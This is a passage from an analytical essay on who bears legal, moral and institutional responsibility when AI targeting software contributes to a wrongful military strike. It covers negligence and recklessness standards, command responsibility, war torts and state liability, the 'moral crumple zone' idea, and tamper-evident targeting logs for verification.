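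An operator who saw the families and approved the strike anyway would have committed a war crime. This operator never looked, which is probably negligence. The ICRC's commentary treats a failure to seek precise information as negligence that deserves at least a disciplinary penalty.

Software also makes recklessness harder to prove. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article by the lawyer Marta Bo, who finds that in most cases where people and machines select targets together, even a standard based on accepting a risk could be too high to meet. An operator who trusts the label on the screen may never become aware of the risk. Perversely, this makes an operator who approves without thinking harder to convict than one who has doubts and approves anyway.

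Now suppose the weapon attacks by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives Bo's example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead heads for a bus full of civilians. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the supervisor's guilt depends on whether the legal system treats failing to act as equivalent to acting. Courts seem to do so only for crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by the death or serious injury they cause, but the Rome Statute defines them by the act of launching or directing the attack. The International Criminal Court might therefore find it harder to convict a supervisor on the loop than an operator in the loop.

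The commander faces a greater risk of prosecution. Crootof sees a clear case for prosecuting someone who recklessly deploys an autonomous weapon in a city when the weapon cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. By the same reasoning, a commander who read two reports of the fault and kept using the software in a town may have been reckless. The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander read and understood the reports.

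Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, though it otherwise seems easier to establish, because tribunals tend to require only something like gross negligence by the commander. An operator who was merely negligent has not committed such a crime, and software cannot commit one.

*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that judges should close this gap by recognising "digital subordinates", so that commanders could be liable for what systems such as Lavender do. The idea suits the warehouse case, where the commander had warnings and could have withdrawn the software. It works less well when a system fails in a way nobody foresaw, because the doctrine assumes that a superior could have prevented the wrong. Judges may also hesitate because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

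The official and the developer are less directly involved in the strike. Crootof argues that such people are directly liable only if they wilfully contributed to a crime. The official's incomplete test results do not prove that. The developer knew more, but only about a fault in the software, not about an attack on this warehouse.

Lesser penalties are more realistic for both. Santoro, in the Modern War Institute article, points out that armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and would apply the same scale to the people who design, buy and test AI. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then face a heavier penalty than one who followed the rules in good faith. Dickinson, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the debate has overlooked administrative accountability. A ministry could dismiss the official or bar the developer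 from future contracts without proving a crime. The families would gain little from either penalty, and Human Rights Watch notes obstacles to holding programmers and developers responsible under civil law.

The case against the state is the simplest because nobody has to prove intent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) also finds that military AI raises no unique issues for this body of law. The unopened footage helps establish the breach, and the state then owes full reparation.

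Enforcing that duty is much harder. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and when Crootof wrote, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it in general. The United States, Russia, China and France had not. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

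### When the operator takes the blame

The operator of the targeting software will probably escape a war-crimes conviction but is still the easiest person to blame, because the log shows the operator's name beside the approval and a disciplinary board does not need proof of intent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

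Elish's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they had to infer its level from a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a pipe that later helped to cause the accident. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error.

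The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how rules can determine who is blamed before an accident happens. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at suddenly taking over in an emergency, but if a pilot fails to do so, the failure counts as the pilot's alone. If an armed force certified targeting software on the condition that a person reviews every output, every wrongful strike would likewise count as a failure of review.

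Elish studies how the public, rather than courts, assigns blame, and includes no military cases. The Navy blamed the crew for the *John S. McCain* collision, which fits the pattern of blame falling on operators. Minab does not fit it so far, because published accounts do not blame any named operator.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. An armed force could likewise withhold judgement on the operator until investigators have examined the software, the display and the orders.

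Supporters of the operator's decision can reply that they never wanted the operator to be powerless, and that blame should match the operator's power to prevent the harm. If the operator of the targeting software had ten minutes and ignored the footage, blame would be fair. But at 90 decisions an hour, the operator had 40 seconds for each, and the commander had chosen that pace. A disciplinary board could let operators defend themselves by showing that the pace, the display or their orders made a proper check impossible, and then investigate whoever was responsible for those conditions. This is a good answer to Elish, but it works only if the board is allowed to investigate the operator's superiors.

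### When nobody answers

Spreading responsibility across the institution creates the opposite danger. The warehouse might still be standing if any one of the four people had acted differently, so each can blame the other three. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described how computer systems are affected by this *problem of many hands*, in which it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. Criminal law does not solve the problem, because it assesses each person's state of mind separately and does not combine four people's negligence into one person's intent.

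*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) accepts that mistakes with autonomous weapons will probably come from linked errors by people and machines, but disputes that accountability gaps are inevitable. It concludes that accountability should cover the whole system. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler goes further, arguing that any gap AI creates results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Filler also warns that AI can become a "moral car wash" for leaders, who come to see a killing as something the system authorised rather than as their own decision.

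Filler's remedy is to give each decision an owner. Developers would answer for the foreseeable limits of their design, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. The record should identify anyone who accepts a risk or takes a shortcut.

In the warehouse case, the developer would have had to sign a list of known faults, and the official a statement that the tests covered only open country. The commander would have had to accept the untested risk in writing before using the software in a town. These signatures would also make it easier for a prosecutor to argue that the commander was reckless rather than negligent, because a commander who had signed for a warning could hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

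The weakness is that people can sign as routinely as they approve targets, or arrange not to receive warnings. Filler also stresses that accountability requires somebody to call people to account, not just a record of who did what. If the commander's own headquarters decides whether to investigate, it may never use the signatures.

Filler's claim that responsibility gaps are a choice is convincing for professional accountability. The chapter's model is the US Navy, which relieves a captain whose ship has a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time, because her job included building a crew that could sail safely without her. The Navy does not need to prove a guilty mind to take away her command. Criminal liability is different, because an armed force cannot make someone guilty by assigning them ownership of a system. If everyone tested the software carefully and reported honestly,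 and people died because it failed in a way no test had revealed, nobody would deserve prison and a responsibility gap would remain.

### Making the state pay

In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed *war torts* to address these losses. A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. The proposal would make states *strictly liable* for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by their autonomous weapons, so a state would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

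One reason for strict liability is that victims could rarely prove who had been careless in designing or using such a complex system. Another is that it gives states a reason to attack less often as well as more carefully. Suppose a state takes reasonable care and 2% of its 1,000 attacks still hit the wrong target. Under a negligence rule it pays nothing, however many attacks it makes. Under strict liability it pays for 20 wrongful attacks, and for 40 if it attacks twice as often.

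Crootof also thinks states might accept responsibility more readily if doing so did not imply a crime. The United States offered to compensate the families of the *Vincennes* victims soon after the attack, while Iran was accusing it of a "criminal act" and a "massacre".

The 2016 proposal has a loophole because it covers only autonomous weapons. In the warehouse strike the software only advised, so the state would not be strictly liable. A government could avoid paying by keeping someone to press the button, which would reward the empty approval that critics of the operator's role complain about. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same title, would close the loophole by making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. That would include harm from mistakes that happen despite care and break no law, for which nobody is currently liable.

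States have little reason to agree to this. Crootof notes that they have shown almost no interest in international tort law, and that an injured family's own government may have political reasons not to sue. In the 2016 article, Crootof therefore suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could bring claims for victims, but states would have to set it up and accept its authority.

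A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq, far too little to affect how it fought. Compensation does not replace prosecution either. Human Rights Watch argues that the right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute serious violations as well as provide reparations.

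### What each position secures

State liability does not depend on whether a country relies on an operator or on its institutions, since the state answers for its army either way. The two approaches differ in what they do about individuals and about future mistakes:

| | A person decides on each attack | Control lies in institutional design |
|---|---|---|
| Individual legal liability | Investigators have a name, but rarely proof of a crime | Convictions are unlikely unless records show who knew of which risk |
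| Moral responsibility | The operator deserves blame if they had the information, time and power to refuse | Those who set the pace and accepted the risks deserve blame, but may be hard to identify |
| Organisational learning | Weak if the inquiry stops at the operator | Strong if people report errors and someone acts on them |

Punishing people can keep a force from learning from its mistakes. If the force dismisses the operator and closes the case, the software will still mistake cold stores for depots. And if everyone who signs for a risk fears prison, people will stop reporting faults. Under a just culture like aviation's, the force would protect an analyst who promptly reported a mistaken approval but could still punish a developer who hid a known fault.

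### Can other states check?

An investigator inside the armed force may be able to establish all these facts, but a foreign government usually cannot. A visiting inspector could confirm that a person sits at every screen, but not how long that person will spend on each target in a war. The force could also change a setting after the visit so that the weapon no longer waits for approval. An institution's quality is no easier to verify, because a ministry can show visitors excellent manuals and test reports even if its commanders ignore them.

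Nuclear arms control worked partly because satellites and inspectors could count missiles. Küsters and Conradie explain that this is harder with AI because two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently depending on how their developers trained them. They call a promise that nobody can verify "cheap talk". Such a promise slows down the state that keeps it and gives the adversary no reason to do the same.

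Four proposals could build some confidence, but each has a weakness. States could publish the results of standard tests of how their models behave in a crisis, but they could stage the tests. They could monitor advanced chips, which inspectors can count, but the number of chips does not show how a weapon behaves. They could report AI-related targeting errors to each other, although governments prefer to hide such errors. An international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, could audit a standard set of limits built into each system, but a state could switch off those limits after the audit.

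Küsters and Conradie propose a ban on *human beyond the loop* systems, meaning those whose attacks nobody can later reconstruct and check for lawfulness. The ban would apply whether or not a person was present, so it could cover a system whose every target an analyst approved, but not an unsupervised drone that keeps a full record. States would not have to agree on what "autonomy" means to apply such a ban, because an inspector could pick a strike and ask for its log.

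Küsters and Conradie would make tamper-proof targeting logs a minimum condition for using such systems. To settle the warehouse case, a log would have to preserve the software's version and output, the data it used, what the operator's screen displayed, and which files the operator opened and for how long. It would also have to show who received the two error reports, who accepted the lack of tests in towns and who set the pace. A language model's written explanation of its choice would not be enough, because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

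Someone outside the unit must also be able to read the log. Nayak and colleagues score cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on how well people can audit them. A weapon scores 0 if no record of its individual actions survives, and 1 only if a body outside the unit that used it can review the record. The weights in their overall control score are illustrative, but the requirement for outside review makes sense for any weapon.

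Engineers can make tampering with a log easy to detect. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an entry creates a mismatch with the next. If the force deposits the latest fingerprint with a neutral body every day, it cannot rewrite the log later without being caught, and the deposit reveals nothing about its targets. This proves only that nobody altered the entries afterwards. They may have been false from the start, or the force may have carried out some strikes with a second system that keeps no log. Outside groups that count strikes might notice the unlogged ones, at least in places where they have sources.

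Secrecy restricts the sharing of logs even more than that of error reports, because a complete log would also reveal which sensors and informants a force relies on. A government might show it to a court or to members of parliament with security clearance, but not to the country it is fighting. The ban would therefore improve accountability at home more than it would build trust between enemies.

The record-keeping requirement would also be hardest to meet for drones like the Molniya, which cannot send back a record before they explode. Their users could record the launch settings, but not what the drones detected before they struck. States that depend on such drones will either resist the ban or argue that the launch settings are a sufficient record.

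A rule about the burden of proof could make logs useful even when no inspector can visit. Nayak and colleagues' model treaty text would make a state responsible for harm from an autonomous cyber weapon unless the state proves an exception, which it could hardly do without good records. Their exception is too generous, because it excuses a state whose weapon met their standard of human control but then acted outside its programmed limits, so the victims of a malfunction would get nothing. Under a stricter version, a court could presume that a strike was unlawful if the state cannot produce the log. That would give every force a reason to keep one, but only if its state had already accepted the court's jurisdiction.
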